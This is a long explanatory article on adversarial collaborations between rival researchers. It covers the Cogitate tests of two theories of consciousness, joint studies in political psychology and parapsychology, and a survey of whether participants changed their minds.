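Using fMRI, the researchers found that an area specialised for faces was connected with both early visual cortex and part of the prefrontal cortex, as the two theories would expect. This result does little to distinguish between the theories, because fMRI is too slow to show whether a connection is brief or sustained. The researchers found no such connections for the area specialised for objects.

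The electrode result is good evidence for GNWT, but it deserves less weight than a preregistered success, because trying a new measure after the planned one fails gives researchers more chances to find a positive result. The researchers here had a sensible reason for trying one, and they labelled the analysis exploratory. The next step would be to preregister this measure and apply it to new recordings.

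### Passes and failures

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They thought failed predictions were more informative than successful ones. They also wanted a formal way to combine results from different methods, which the field does not yet have. Multiplying all the Bayes factors together would not work, because many of them come from the same people looking at the same images.

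Counting the predictions each theory passed would overstate the support for IIT, because advocates of many other theories also expect the back of the brain to carry information about what a person sees, and some expect that activity to last as long as the experience. Sustained synchrony is more distinctive of IIT, and IIT failed that test. The orientation result is a problem for GNWT, but also for rival theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience.

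The table shows the results judged by the preregistered criteria. IIT passed one of its two critical predictions, while GNWT did not clearly pass any of its three.

| Theory | Prediction | Status beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | The posterior cortex carries information about category and orientation | Non-critical | Passed |
| IIT | Adding prefrontal activity does not improve decoding | Non-critical | Passed |
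| IIT | Posterior activity carries content for as long as the image lasts | Critical | Passed for category, but not for orientation |
| IIT | Specialised areas stay synchronised with early visual cortex | Critical | Failed, with few electrodes in early visual cortex |
| GNWT | The prefrontal cortex carries information about category and orientation | Critical | Unclear: passed for category, largely failed for orientation |
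| GNWT | The prefrontal cortex ignites when an image appears and again when it disappears | Critical | Failed: responses at the start only |
| GNWT | Specialised areas briefly synchronise with the prefrontal cortex | Critical | Failed on the preregistered measure, supported by the exploratory one |

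## How did the theorists and their critics respond to the consciousness results?

The results became public almost two years before the Nature paper appeared. The consortium first showed them to the theorists at a meeting in Paris, then presented them in June 2023 at a conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness in New York. Ferrante and colleagues posted a preprint at the same time and submitted it to Nature, where it went through several rounds of revision.

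### A bottle of Madeira

The New York meeting also settled a bet. In 1998 the philosopher David Chalmers bet the neuroscientist Christof Koch a crate of fine wine that in 25 years researchers would still be unable to say where in the brain consciousness arises. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), an essay by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, describes how Koch conceded on stage and handed Chalmers a bottle of Madeira.

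By then Koch was one of IIT's main advocates, and Chalmers had helped to plan the Cogitate experiment. But the bet was about whether anyone would have found the answer by 2023, so Koch could concede it without giving up IIT. He was still defending the theory when the Nature paper appeared.

### The charge of pseudoscience

Within months of the presentation, more than a hundred academics signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. According to Gomez-Marin's reconstruction in *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* (2023), their main argument was that no experiment could falsify IIT as a whole.

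Gomez-Marin, a neuroscientist, thought the signatories should apologise. He pointed out that the researchers had agreed on the predictions and methods in advance, and accused the critics of belittling the predictions once the results were known. He suspected that they really objected to IIT's links with panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of nature. He also feared for the whole field, because a science journalist had told him about an article in Nature on how "consciousness research is pseudoscience".

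His claim about the critics' motives is speculation. His point about the agreed predictions is stronger, but it answers only part of the charge. IIT's advocates took a risk by preregistering their predictions, but Cogitate never measured phi, so its results could not show that IIT's mathematical core is testable. The results could not show that GNWT's core is testable either, yet the letter did not call GNWT pseudoscience. In a later joint piece, Seth and Gomez-Marin wrote that the charge was unwarranted, but they also criticized how IIT's side had defended itself. In the New York Times, Zimmer (2025) observed that the project had run into the same aggressive conflicts it was meant to avoid.

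### What IIT's advocates conceded

The Nature paper came with separate discussions by the neutral researchers and by each camp. Writing for IIT, Melanie Boly, Koch and Giulio Tononi conceded that the results do not support their prediction of sustained synchrony at the back of the brain. They thought the small number of electrodes in early visual cortex was quite possibly the reason. They also allowed that they might have predicted the wrong rhythm and that the synchrony might occur in slower ones.

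Cogitate's data give the idea about slower rhythms little support, because the slow synchrony that the electrodes did show ended before the images disappeared.

Boly, Koch and Tononi had a more promising explanation for why information about a face's direction faded after half a second. The eyes make tiny movements even when a person looks steadily at one point, and these seemed to become more frequent at about that time. Each movement shifts the image slightly, so different cells in early visual cortex respond to it. An analysis that looks for one constant pattern could miss information that is still there. If this is right, correcting for eye position should make the information reappear.

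Boly, Koch and Tononi read other results as support for IIT. Only a few electrodes picked up activity that lasted as long as the image did, which they took as a sign that local changes are enough to alter an experience, without any broadcast across the brain. They also said the results corroborate IIT's claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness and the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary. That goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers only recorded brain activity and did not switch any region off.

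A year earlier, in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How Adversarial Collaboration Makes Better Science & Better Scientists* (2024), Koch had said that scientists "invent all sorts of reasons" to dismiss data that conflict with their theories, such as that someone collected the data incorrectly. His own side's complaint about the electrodes is fairer than that, since twelve is very few and the consortium acknowledged the problem. But the only change Boly, Koch and Tononi made to IIT was to suggest that the rhythm might be different.

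### What Dehaene conceded

In *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Stanislas Dehaene (2026) acknowledged the main failure of his theory, GNWT. He said the prediction of a second prefrontal burst at the end of an image "did not work". He added that it was not a core prediction of the theory, because it depends on where a person's attention is.

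The published plan included this condition, so Dehaene did not invent it after seeing the results, but he had also approved a pass-or-fail criterion that left it out.

Dehaene argued that participants were aware of each image only briefly, then thought about something else and didn't notice when it disappeared. He called it naive to assume that people are aware of whatever is in front of their eyes for as long as it is there. If he is right, the short prefrontal burst lasts about as long as the experience does. He suggested making the image's disappearance matter more to participants, for example by having an object move behind a screen.

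Dehaene argued that the instruments were too coarse to detect the missing information about orientation and identity. Studies of individual prefrontal cells in monkeys have identified which of 10 to 15 pictures an animal was seeing, even when a new picture appeared every tenth of a second. His defence is reasonable but incomplete, because the same instruments did detect a face's direction at the back of the brain. He must also assume that prefrontal cells with different preferences are more finely mixed than cells there.

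He also objected to counting sustained activity at the back of the brain as a success for IIT. Visual cells respond selectively even under general anaesthesia, so GNWT's advocates expect this activity too, but regard it as unconscious. Cogitate's first experiment had no unseen images for comparison, so it could not show which activity was conscious.

Dehaene then tested his explanation with Lucia Melloni, one of Cogitate's leaders, and two colleagues. They used the psychological refractory period, the delay that occurs when a person has to deal with two things in quick succession. Participants saw images like Cogitate's and had to make a decision about a sound played close to when an image appeared or disappeared. If becoming aware of an image occupies the workspace, the decision about the sound should be delayed.

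The start of an image delayed the decision considerably, even when the image required no response. The end of an image had a very small effect, which Dehaene thinks could come from participants' expectations. *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, a 2026 preprint, explains that such a test was needed because earlier studies had not directly measured when people have conscious access to an image.

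These results make Dehaene's account of the missing burst more credible. They will not persuade an advocate of IIT, who can accept that the image stops competing with other tasks and still hold that the person goes on seeing it. The method measures how long an image occupies a mental bottleneck, and the two camps disagree about whether the person experiences the image for the same length of time.

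GNWT's advocates have since changed what they commit to. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), who include Lionel Naccache, one of GNWT's developers, set out a plan for a new study of monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They call the burst at the end of an image only a "weak theoretical commitment" and write that the workspace actively maintains a content for as long as the individual is conscious of it. In Cogitate, GNWT predicted that the brain stores the content silently between bursts, and Dehaene repeated in his lecture that the workspace need not stay active throughout a long experience. The protocol's claim about active maintenance and Dehaene's statement both date from February 2026, and it is hard to see how one experiment could test both.

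Dehaene gave up another claim more fully. Workspace theorists had proposed the P3b, a late electrical response in the brain, as a signature of consciousness. Dehaene now accepts that it can be absent when people see something but do not have to report it. Most of the evidence for this came from other experiments, though early results from Cogitate's second experiment also suggest it.

### Were the predictions too peripheral?

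Both camps kept the core claims of their theories despite their failed predictions. Seth pointed out in Nautilus that the predictions did not test those core claims. He called this a pity, but necessary to make the theories comparable. A shared experiment has to test something that both sides make predictions about, and for these theories that was the location and timing of brain activity. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another consciousness project, acknowledges that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to the same compromise.

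A second weakness is that rival theories often predict the same result. Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, applies the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one whose result is very likely if the hypothesis is true and very unlikely if it is false. His example is the 1919 eclipse expedition. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arc seconds, and Newton's predicted 0.87. The two measurements were 1.98 and 1.61, much closer to Einstein's figure.

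Cogitate's test of where the brain holds information was not severe in this sense. Suppose a rival theory also predicts that the information will be at the back of the brain, and the probability of finding it there is 95% under IIT and 90% under the rival. Finding it there would give a Bayes factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which would hardly favour IIT over the rival.

Negro still thinks the experiment was informative, and that Dehaene was rational to keep his theory while waiting for the second experiment. He proposes judging a prediction by whether the theorists made it before seeing the data, how closely it is tied to the theory's core, and how bold it is. By these standards, sustained synchrony was a good test of IIT, since few other theories predict it and Tononi's side derived it from their account of how the parts of an experience bind together. But they argue only that such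 binding is likely to produce synchrony, so they can drop the prediction without giving up their account of binding.

Ferrante and colleagues had anticipated the criticism when they chose to test the proposed biology instead of the core of either theory. They argued that theorists can change the biology and keep the core, but that such changes usually weaken the case for the theory, because the theory was the reason for choosing that biology. If a theory needs repeated repairs, researchers can reasonably lose interest in it.

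Another objection was that the experiment tracked the brain's processing of images, not consciousness. The consortium answered that it aimed to challenge two theories, not to discover which brain activity produces experience, and that clear images made a theory's failures harder to excuse.

This is a good defence of the failures but not of the passes. It also suggests giving more weight to a theorist's repair if it leads to a new prediction that turns out to be right. Dehaene's account of the missing burst has passed one such test, but IIT's suggestions about slower rhythms and eye movements have not yet been tested in this way.

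### Too many theories, too few measurements

In an October 2026 review, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige trace the problem to what researchers measure. They argue that when an adversarial test counts against one theory's prediction, it also counts against every other theory that makes the same prediction. They examined twelve accounts of consciousness and recorded what each predicts about ten measurable things. Of the ten accounts that try to explain why a particular content becomes conscious, six make explicit predictions about activity in the cortex, and three more can reasonably be interpreted as doing so. Only one makes an explicit positive prediction about the number of actions competing for control of the body.

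The experiments were similarly narrow. Of the 45 in their main sample, 32 used emotionally neutral images, and none used content chosen to be pleasant or unpleasant. Under their loosest rule for including studies, 6 of 57 had emotional content.

The observation about shared predictions is convincing, and the Cogitate researchers had made it themselves. The proposed gaps are less certain, because Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige chose the theories and studies by judgement, and three of their ten categories overlap with a theory of their own. When they used an independent list of twelve categories, every category was addressed by at least one theory.

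New measurements also help only if the theories predict different results. The review found one possible disagreement, over whether consciousness is involved when involuntary bodily processes come into conflict. Researchers cannot test this yet because they have no validated way to tell, without asking, whether someone is conscious of a signal from inside the body.

### Cogitate's second experiment

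The second experiment addresses Dehaene's complaint that the first had no unseen images. Participants play a difficult video game while faces and objects appear in the background. On only a few trials, the researchers ask participants whether they saw the image. They wait at least half a second after it appears, so they can compare seen with unseen images before reporting affects the brain.

Dehaene showed some early results in his lecture. Seen images produced two electrical responses, starting at about 0.2 and 0.35 seconds, while the P3b appeared only after the prompt. This supports his new position on the P3b, but it does not show whether IIT or GNWT is right about where consciousness arises. The full results were still unpublished in February 2026.

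### Monkeys and mice

In the animal study, Gibbons and colleagues will record from individual cells while monkeys and mice respond to some images or sounds and ignore others. They will also interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in monkeys and light that silences cells in mice. Cogitate could only observe the prefrontal cortex, but this study can test how interfering with it affects other parts of the brain.

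The researchers will treat a Bayes factor as strong evidence only if it is above 10 or below one tenth. A factor of 10 would move someone from 50% confidence to 91%. Many of Cogitate's Bayes factors would not have met this standard.

The criteria for passing are less demanding. GNWT passes the interference test if disturbing the prefrontal cortex changes how well a decoder identifies the stimulus from activity in the parietal cortex, which is further back (in mice, the decoder must do worse). IIT passes if decoding from the parietal and sensory areas remains better than chance. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, with chance at 50%, both theories would pass. The criteria for location, timing and synchrony are also compatible, so both theories could pass every test in the study.

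The plan depends on the assumption that the animals consciously perceive the stimuli, including the ones they ignore. Gibbons and colleagues cite earlier evidence for this and say they will not treat their results as definitive proof for or against either theory. They have published the plan but no results.

### INTREPID and active inference

The INTREPID project compares IIT with two other theories. One is neurorepresentationalism, part of a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. The other is based on active inference, the idea that people reduce their uncertainty by choosing what to sample next, for instance by moving their eyes or shifting their attention. According to this theory, what a person is conscious of can change only through active inference.

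The test uses motion-induced blindness, an illusion in which a stationary spot at the edge of vision seems to vanish when a pattern moves around it. In the active condition, participants look towards the place where the spot vanished and press a button when they see it again. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the researchers move the whole display to replay the eye movements from the active condition. The eyes receive the same input in both conditions, but participants decide to look only in the active one.

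The active-inference theorists predict that the spot will return sooner in the active condition. In a second experiment, the researchers remove the spot before people in the passive condition can notice it, and test whether people in the active condition see it anyway.

If looking makes no difference, or makes people slower, the researchers will count that as strong evidence against the active-inference theory. If looking makes people faster, the result would do less to separate the theories, because IIT and neurorepresentationalism predict either a difference in the same direction or no difference. The passive condition reduces active inference but doesn't eliminate it, because participants can still shift their attention. The experiment therefore tests whether less active inference delays a change in experience, not whether the change requires active inference.

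Laboratories in Melbourne and Jena are running the experiments and will analyse the data separately. The theorists have also recorded how confident they are in each prediction, so a failed prediction will count for more if they were confident in it. Seth, who was marginally involved in INTREPID, told readers in April 2025 to expect results soon, but data collection was still under way when the plan for this test appeared that December. INTREPID's researchers ask readers not to judge the outcome until the team has combined the results of all the project's experiments.

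### Higher-order and recurrent theories

Templeton's other projects cover higher-order and recurrent theories. According to higher-order theories, a person is conscious of something only if the brain also represents its own state of perceiving it. According to recurrent theories, feedback within the sensory areas is enough for consciousness. No results from these projects appear to have been published yet.

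The two kinds of theory do make different claims. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige note that higher-order theories predict cases in which people's visual processing stays normal but they become worse at judging their own accuracy. Recurrent theory implies that people can have experiences they cannot access or report. That claim is especially hard to test because researchers usually learn what people experience by asking them.

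## Does the method work on political and other bitter disputes?

Rivals have completed joint studies even in political psychology and in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. The open letter about IIT showed how badly researchers can fall out over a theory with no obvious political meaning. Psychologists who study politics have a further reason to distrust each other, because a finding about conservatives or liberals may embarrass the researcher's own side. In parapsychology, the two sides disagree about whether such abilities are even possible.

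### Who is more rigid?

Some psychologists, in a tradition going back to Theodor Adorno's *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), hold that conservatism stems from rigid thinking and a need for certainty. Others expect the left and right to be equally rigid overall, because members of any group have social reasons to resist facts that count against it. Still others expect rigidity at both extremes, which could be true whether or not the right is more rigid overall.

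*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published work supporting each view. A moderator who had published work supporting neither view analysed the data and took no part in the design. The University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project helped pay for the work.

The adversaries first had to agree on what rigidity is. They listed 44 measures from earlier research, and each of them rated every measure independently. They noted how strongly they expected it to correlate with conservatism and whether it was mixed up with ideology. Many questionnaires on dogmatism, for example, contain political items, so people can score as dogmatic because of what they believe instead of how they think. Only one measure satisfied everybody, which was how far people change a belief when they see evidence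 for a claim:

updating = rating of the claim's accuracy after the evidence − rating before it

Participants gave both ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted less updating as more rigidity.

The claims also had to be fair to both sides. The researchers tested 26 pairs of opposing political statements and 46 sources on 2,012 Americans. They kept pairs in which one statement appealed to the left and the other to the right, and sources that both sides trusted about equally. For one pair, some participants rated the claim that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the rest rated the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. They then read that university research supported the claim they had rated, and rated that claim again.

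The first study had 2,455 participants after exclusions. The second had 3,726, including extra recruits who called themselves very liberal or very conservative, and presented the evidence as a blog post. Most people moved towards the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, liberals moved by 14.7 and conservatives by 12.8.

Each of these gaps is about a tenth of a standard deviation, half of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The paper's summary gives a lower figure, about 0.05. Pooling the two samples shrinks the gap to close to that figure, because the second study had more liberals and its participants updated less overall. The gaps within each study are therefore a better guide.

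The next table uses the combined data from all 6,181 participants. It shows how many points updating changed for each one-standard-deviation increase in a measure of politics. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure of politics | Change in updating |
|---|---|
| Calls self conservative, in general | −0.95* |
| Calls self conservative on social issues | −1.04* |
| Calls self conservative on economic issues | −0.63* |
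| Holds conservative views on specific social issues | +0.15 |
| Holds conservative views on specific economic issues | −0.13 |
| Distance from the political centre, in general | −1.53* |
| Distance from the centre on social issues | −1.03* |
| Distance from the centre on economic issues | −1.34* |

Results from the same people differed depending on how the researchers measured political views. The right was slightly more rigid when people labelled themselves, but left and right did not differ when the measure was people's views on abortion and other specific issues. When the measure was distance from the centre, people at the extremes were more rigid. People on the far right updated least when the researchers used general or social labels, but on specific economic issues, updating fell more steeply on the far left.

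The adversaries agreed on the size and direction of these effects. They concluded that moderates were the least rigid and that, if any side was especially rigid, it was the right, particularly the far right. They also doubted that such small effects have much practical use.

Bowes and colleagues had deliberately not agreed in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, so they accept that people will read the result differently. Someone who thinks the right is more rigid can point out that the significant differences between left and right all went the same way, despite materials chosen to be fair, while someone who expects symmetry can point to effects close to zero and the lack of a difference on specific issues. Leaving the threshold open probably made the study easier to agree on, but it also meant that neither side could be clearly proved wrong. Still, a difference of about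 one point on a scale from −100 to 100 is poor support for any sweeping claim about conservative minds.

The agreed measure can also make people look rigid when they have updated correctly. If evidence has a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of a claim, someone who was 50% confident in the claim should move up 25 points, while someone who was 90% confident should move up only about 6. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that people who already agree with a claim have less room to move. Balancing the statements reduces this problem when comparing left with right, but the problem could still affect the results for extremists if they start with stronger opinions.

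### Do accuracy prompts work on Republicans?

The dispute about accuracy prompts began with the kind of critique that Kahneman disliked. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, had found no significant difference in how well the prompts worked on liberals and conservatives. A group led by Sander van der Linden wrote to the journal Psychological Science that Gordon Pennycook's earlier work showed "little to no effect" among Republicans. Pennycook told Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*, that this critique put the whole approach in doubt, because most research on misinformation sharing in the United States concerns Republicans.

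Members of both camps coauthored *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel and colleagues, 2024). They preregistered a joint analysis of 21 existing experiments with 27,828 participants. Participants saw true and false headlines laid out like Facebook posts and said whether they would share them. The main outcome was discernment, or how much more willing people were to share true headlines than false ones. The rivals ran 70 statistical models, which differed in choices such as how to define a Republican.

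In all 70 models, the prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives. In half of the models, the improvement appeared smaller than among Democrats. Depending on the analysis, the prompts reduced the sharing of false headlines by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats. The partisan difference was significant for prompts that ask people to evaluate a single headline, and one of the teams had regarded those prompts as a critical test.

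Pennycook told Fleischman that both camps now accept that there is a clear effect among Republicans, but they did not agree on whether it is smaller than the effect among Democrats. Pennycook also said that van der Linden's side mostly confirmed its original hypothesis in the analyses it had named beforehand as most central.

The 70 models all use the same participants, so they are not 70 separate confirmations. But they show that the benefit for Republicans does not depend on one analyst's choices, which is enough to reject the claim in the letter. The weaker claim, that the prompts help Republicans less, depends on choices that reasonable analysts still disagree about.

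### Why do students want to cancel talks?

The proponents and critics in the academic-freedom project disagreed about motives. They surveyed 1,003 German university students, each of whom read descriptions of four fictional campus talks on subjects such as gender identity and the Muslim headscarf. They randomly varied whether the speaker's view was progressive or conservative, and whether the speaker was a professor presenting research or a journalist giving an opinion. They also varied whether the talk included a policy recommendation and whether groups on campus had criticised it. Students said whether the university should cancel the talk, withdraw a teaching offer, remove the speaker's book from the library or allow protests.

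| What might raise support for restrictions? | Proponents expected | Critics expected | Effect on support for cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conservative view | An increase | No difference | +31 percentage points |
| An opinion instead of research | No difference | An increase | +7 points |
| A policy recommendation | No difference | An increase | +7 points |
| Criticism from groups on campus | No difference | An increase | No measurable effect |

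Each side was right about two of the four, but the effect of a conservative view was by far the largest. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that students penalised opinions and policy recommendations only when the view was conservative. About 70% of the sample leaned left, but the results changed little when the researchers reweighted the data to balance left and right.

The proponents had preregistered that a restriction would count as a problem if it had 20% support. When a professor presented conservative research, with no recommendation and no criticism from campus groups, 23% of students would have cancelled the talk, compared with 6% for progressive research. 19% would have withdrawn the teaching offer, and 11% would have removed the book. Support for cancelling therefore passed the benchmark, and support for withdrawing the offer just missed it. Neither would have reached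 a benchmark of 25%.

Support for allowing protests was 65%, but it was still 45% when the research was progressive, so passing the benchmark there is weak evidence of discrimination against conservatives. In its main text, *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* attributes the 20% figure to the proponents and includes no separate verdict on it from the critics.

The critics suspected that students reject conservative views because they expect those views to hurt vulnerable groups. In a second experiment, with 1,117 students, the researchers described a possible harm for both progressive and conservative views. Describing a harm raised support for cancelling by only 4 points, while support was still 20 points higher when the view was conservative rather than progressive.

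In a third experiment, 1,233 students also rated how harmful they found each view. The results gave the critics much better support. Perceived harm accounted for between 49% and 66% of the effect of a conservative view, depending on the restriction, though this share did not differ significantly from the remainder. The two camps jointly concluded that the evidence supports both.

That conclusion may be slightly too favorable to the critics. The researchers could assign views to students at random, but not how harmful the students thought those views were. A student who dislikes a view may call it harmful for that reason, and some viewpoint discrimination would then count as concern for others. The researchers concede in their joint paper that perceptions of harm are not free from ideological bias. The 20% benchmark, by comparison, did little to settle the argument, because one camp had chosen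 it and the experiments could not show that it was the right figure.

### A sceptic and a believer stare at strangers

Marilyn Schlitz believes there is good evidence for psychic abilities, and Richard Wiseman doubts it. In the early 1990s each tested whether people can sense when someone they can't see is staring at them. Schlitz got positive results and Wiseman did not, so they ran the experiment together in Wiseman's laboratory in 1995.

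*Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* describes how Wiseman and Schlitz each tested 16 people with the same equipment and procedure. The participant sat in one room while electrodes on two fingers recorded changes in the skin that accompany arousal. In another room, the experimenter watched the participant on a screen during half of the 30-second trials and looked away during the rest.

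Schlitz's participants were more aroused when she was staring, by an amount that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. Wiseman's participants showed no significant difference. But when the two compared their results directly, the gap was not significant either (p = 0.17), so the first study was only weak evidence that the experimenters had different effects.

Wiseman and Schlitz considered several explanations in print, including fraud by one of them. To guard against tampering, each had copied both experimenters' data to a personal disk every evening. They thought a flaw in the method unlikely, because it should have affected both sets of results. They also considered that Schlitz might have been better at drawing out people's psychic ability, or that both experimenters might have used psychic powers to get the results they wanted.

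A second joint study, in Schlitz's laboratory with 35 participants for each researcher, produced the same pattern, and her result was again only just significant. *Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006) then looked for the cause. In the earlier studies, the same person had welcomed the participant and done the staring. In the new one, with 100 participants, the two roles were randomly assigned, so that Schlitz did both, Wiseman did both, or they split them. If Schlitz's manner with participants explained her results, the effect should appear whenever she did the welcoming, and if her staring explained them, whenever she did the staring.

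Neither happened. In the conference version, published in the Parapsychological Association's *Proceedings of Presented Papers* (2005), results did not depend on who welcomed the participant (p = 0.50) or who stared (p = 0.64). Even when Schlitz did both, participants were no more aroused during staring, so there was no longer a difference to explain.

The adversaries suggested that the earlier positive results could have come from chance or a hidden flaw, or that a real psychic effect could have failed to appear in the third study because, for example, the experimenters had lost their enthusiasm. They predicted that sceptics would prefer the first explanation and believers the second. The first is more convincing, since Schlitz's earlier results were barely significant and the third study had better equipment and tighter safeguards. However, the researchers had planned for 140 participants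 and ran short of time and money. Only 25 people had Schlitz in both roles, so the study could have missed a small effect that depended on her doing both.

Even a strong positive result might not have persuaded a sceptic. Someone who initially put the chance of a psychic effect at one in a million would raise it to only about one in ten thousand after a Bayes factor of 100.

### A test of precognition

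The Transparent Psi Project aimed to produce evidence that both believers in psychic abilities and sceptics would trust. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem had reported that people were right 53.07% of the time when guessing which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture, although the computer chose the side at random after they had guessed. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues drafted a plan to repeat the experiment and sent it to 15 experts who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it (*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, 2023). After two rounds of review, the panel agreed that the method was of high quality and secure against questionable research practices.

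The safeguards went well beyond preregistration. The software sent each result straight to a public repository, where any change would leave a trace. Laboratories filmed trial sessions to show that they followed the procedure, and outside auditors monitored the project. Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

The result fits the sceptics' theory that biased methods and selective publication produced the positive findings in parapsychology. Kekecs and colleagues acknowledge that one failed replication cannot establish this for the whole field. But believers will find it hard to blame the method, because 15 experts on their side helped to improve and approve it. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) report in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* that Bem himself took part in the design process.

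Walleczek and colleagues used the agreed procedures again in three studies with 26,483 participants. The first found no precognition, but a closer look suggested that people were guessing slightly worse than chance, at 49.48%. The second study tested this reversed effect and found it, at 49.65% (p = 0.013). The third and largest did not, at 50.07%. Walleczek and colleagues consider a false positive the more plausible explanation for the reversed effect. If they had stopped after the second study, a protocol that both camps had approved would have appeared to confirm an anomaly.

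### Does hostility prevent collaboration?

Cowan and colleagues thought the debate over recovered memories might be too emotional for joint work. Schlitz and Wiseman's conference paper, by contrast, names the related debate over false memories as one where researchers should try joint projects. It also mentions obstacles such as distrust, acrimonious past debates, and opposing camps that attend different conferences and read different journals.

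The political and parapsychological projects show that researchers can collaborate on a bitterly disputed subject. But researchers can disagree calmly about a subject that makes other people furious. Clark, Costello and Tetlock, three of the rigidity study's seven authors, were not bitter opponents, since they also co-wrote *Keep your enemies close*, which recommends adversarial collaboration. The accuracy-prompt project is a better test because it grew out of a published attack. The academic-freedom project is too, because it brought together the researchers behind a controversial study and scholars who rejected its conclusions.

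Joint work may reduce hostility. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* suggests that it could turn adversaries into "sparring partners", but does not test this. Adversaries surveyed by Isch and colleagues mostly recalled only minor conflicts, though nobody from an abandoned project replied.

Cowan and colleagues could still be right about the most emotional disputes, because the researchers who most dislike each other are the least likely to start a project together. Rivals who do agree to work together can guard against distrust without becoming friends. Bowes and colleagues gave the analysis to a moderator, and Wiseman and Schlitz each kept a copy of the other's data.

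## How often do rivals change their minds?

Until 2025 nobody had systematically asked adversarial collaborators about the experience, including whether it had changed their minds. Isch and colleagues approached 87 people who had taken part in 18 projects, and 29 from 13 of the projects responded. Of these, 24 filled in a questionnaire and the other five gave interviews. Three had been arbiters, so at most 26 had defended a position that they could have changed.

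### Ten yes, seven no, twelve complicated

Of the 29 respondents, 10 (about 34%) described belief updating, 7 (24%) described none, and 12 (41%) gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated.

Some of the twelve objected to the question. One wrote that "Scientists' priors are not relevant for science!" Others said that each theory had evolved a bit, or that they now knew when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did. These last two answers describe a limited change of mind, such as going from thinking a claim is generally true to thinking it is true only under some conditions. Counting only the ten clear cases therefore probably understates how many people changed their views at all.

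Some of the ten may not have changed their own minds. The questionnaire asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so a respondent could say yes because the opponent had. One person whose model had done well saw no need to change and said the other team probably had changed, "but they were slow to come around".

Respondents also had different amounts at stake. Some had published the conflicting results themselves. One had joined partly because other people were doing most of the work, and others had followed a senior colleague into the project. Respondents with less at stake may report no change because they had no strong view to begin with.

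### Nobody lost

No respondent said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards their view. Five respondents thought their opponent had moved too little, given the evidence. Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

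The results may really have been mixed, as the arbiters thought. One arbiter, who had overseen several projects, had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but said the results had not warranted it because both sides had perhaps been exaggerating beforehand. Arbiters have no theory to defend, so they are better witnesses on this point than the adversaries, but there were only three of them.

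Mixed results can't be the whole explanation. If the results had favoured each side about equally often, some respondents should have said they came out slightly behind. Either people who did badly were less likely to reply, or respondents judged the results in their own favour, or both. The survey can't show which. Isch and colleagues also suggest that researchers who suspect their theory is weak may avoid these projects.

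Many participants did, however, change their minds about how far to trust behavioural science. One became more convinced that researchers design many experiments in ways that help to support an argument. The arbiters, who could see what each team would have done without an opponent, thought that the teams' separate choices would have led to confident and contradictory results.

### Harder, but worth repeating

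Most respondents found the work harder than other projects of similar size, mainly because they had to discuss every choice of method at length. One was anxious at first because the colleague who proposed the project was "roughly 10 times more accomplished".

Respondents most often said there had been no conflict. In one team, surprising results caused mild defensiveness, which the members overcame with "copious amounts of coffee and cake". The arbiters remembered more conflict, and had sometimes paused heated meetings or negotiated with each camp in separate email threads. The adversaries may have noticed little conflict because the arbiters were dealing with it.

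A majority of authors rated the quality of their joint work above that of their other publications, and none rated it lower. They were judging their own papers, though, and people tend to think well of work that took them a lot of effort.

Of the 29, 27 said they would take part in another adversarial collaboration. Eighteen were eager, and nine would do it only in the right circumstances, such as with a carefully chosen opponent. Of the other two, one said no and one had retired. It is easy to agree to a hypothetical project, but so many would hardly have agreed if the experience had been miserable.

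### What 29 answers can support

Every respondent came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one. None of the people whose collaborations collapsed replied, and they are the most likely to have found their opponents impossible to work with. Others from failed projects were never on the list, because a literature search usually can't find a project that failed early.

Even for the projects on the list, the share could be anywhere from 11% (10 out of 87), if none of the 58 people who didn't answer had updated their beliefs, to 78% (68 out of 87), if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't rule them out. Even for a random sample of 29 people, the margin of error would run from about 20% to 53%, and this sample wasn't random. Some respondents had also worked on the same project and were describing the same result.

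Memory is another problem. The projects on the list date from 1988 to 2024, so some of the people approached would have had to recall what they believed decades earlier. People will report too little change if they remember their old view as closer to their present one than it was, and too much if they want to seem open-minded.

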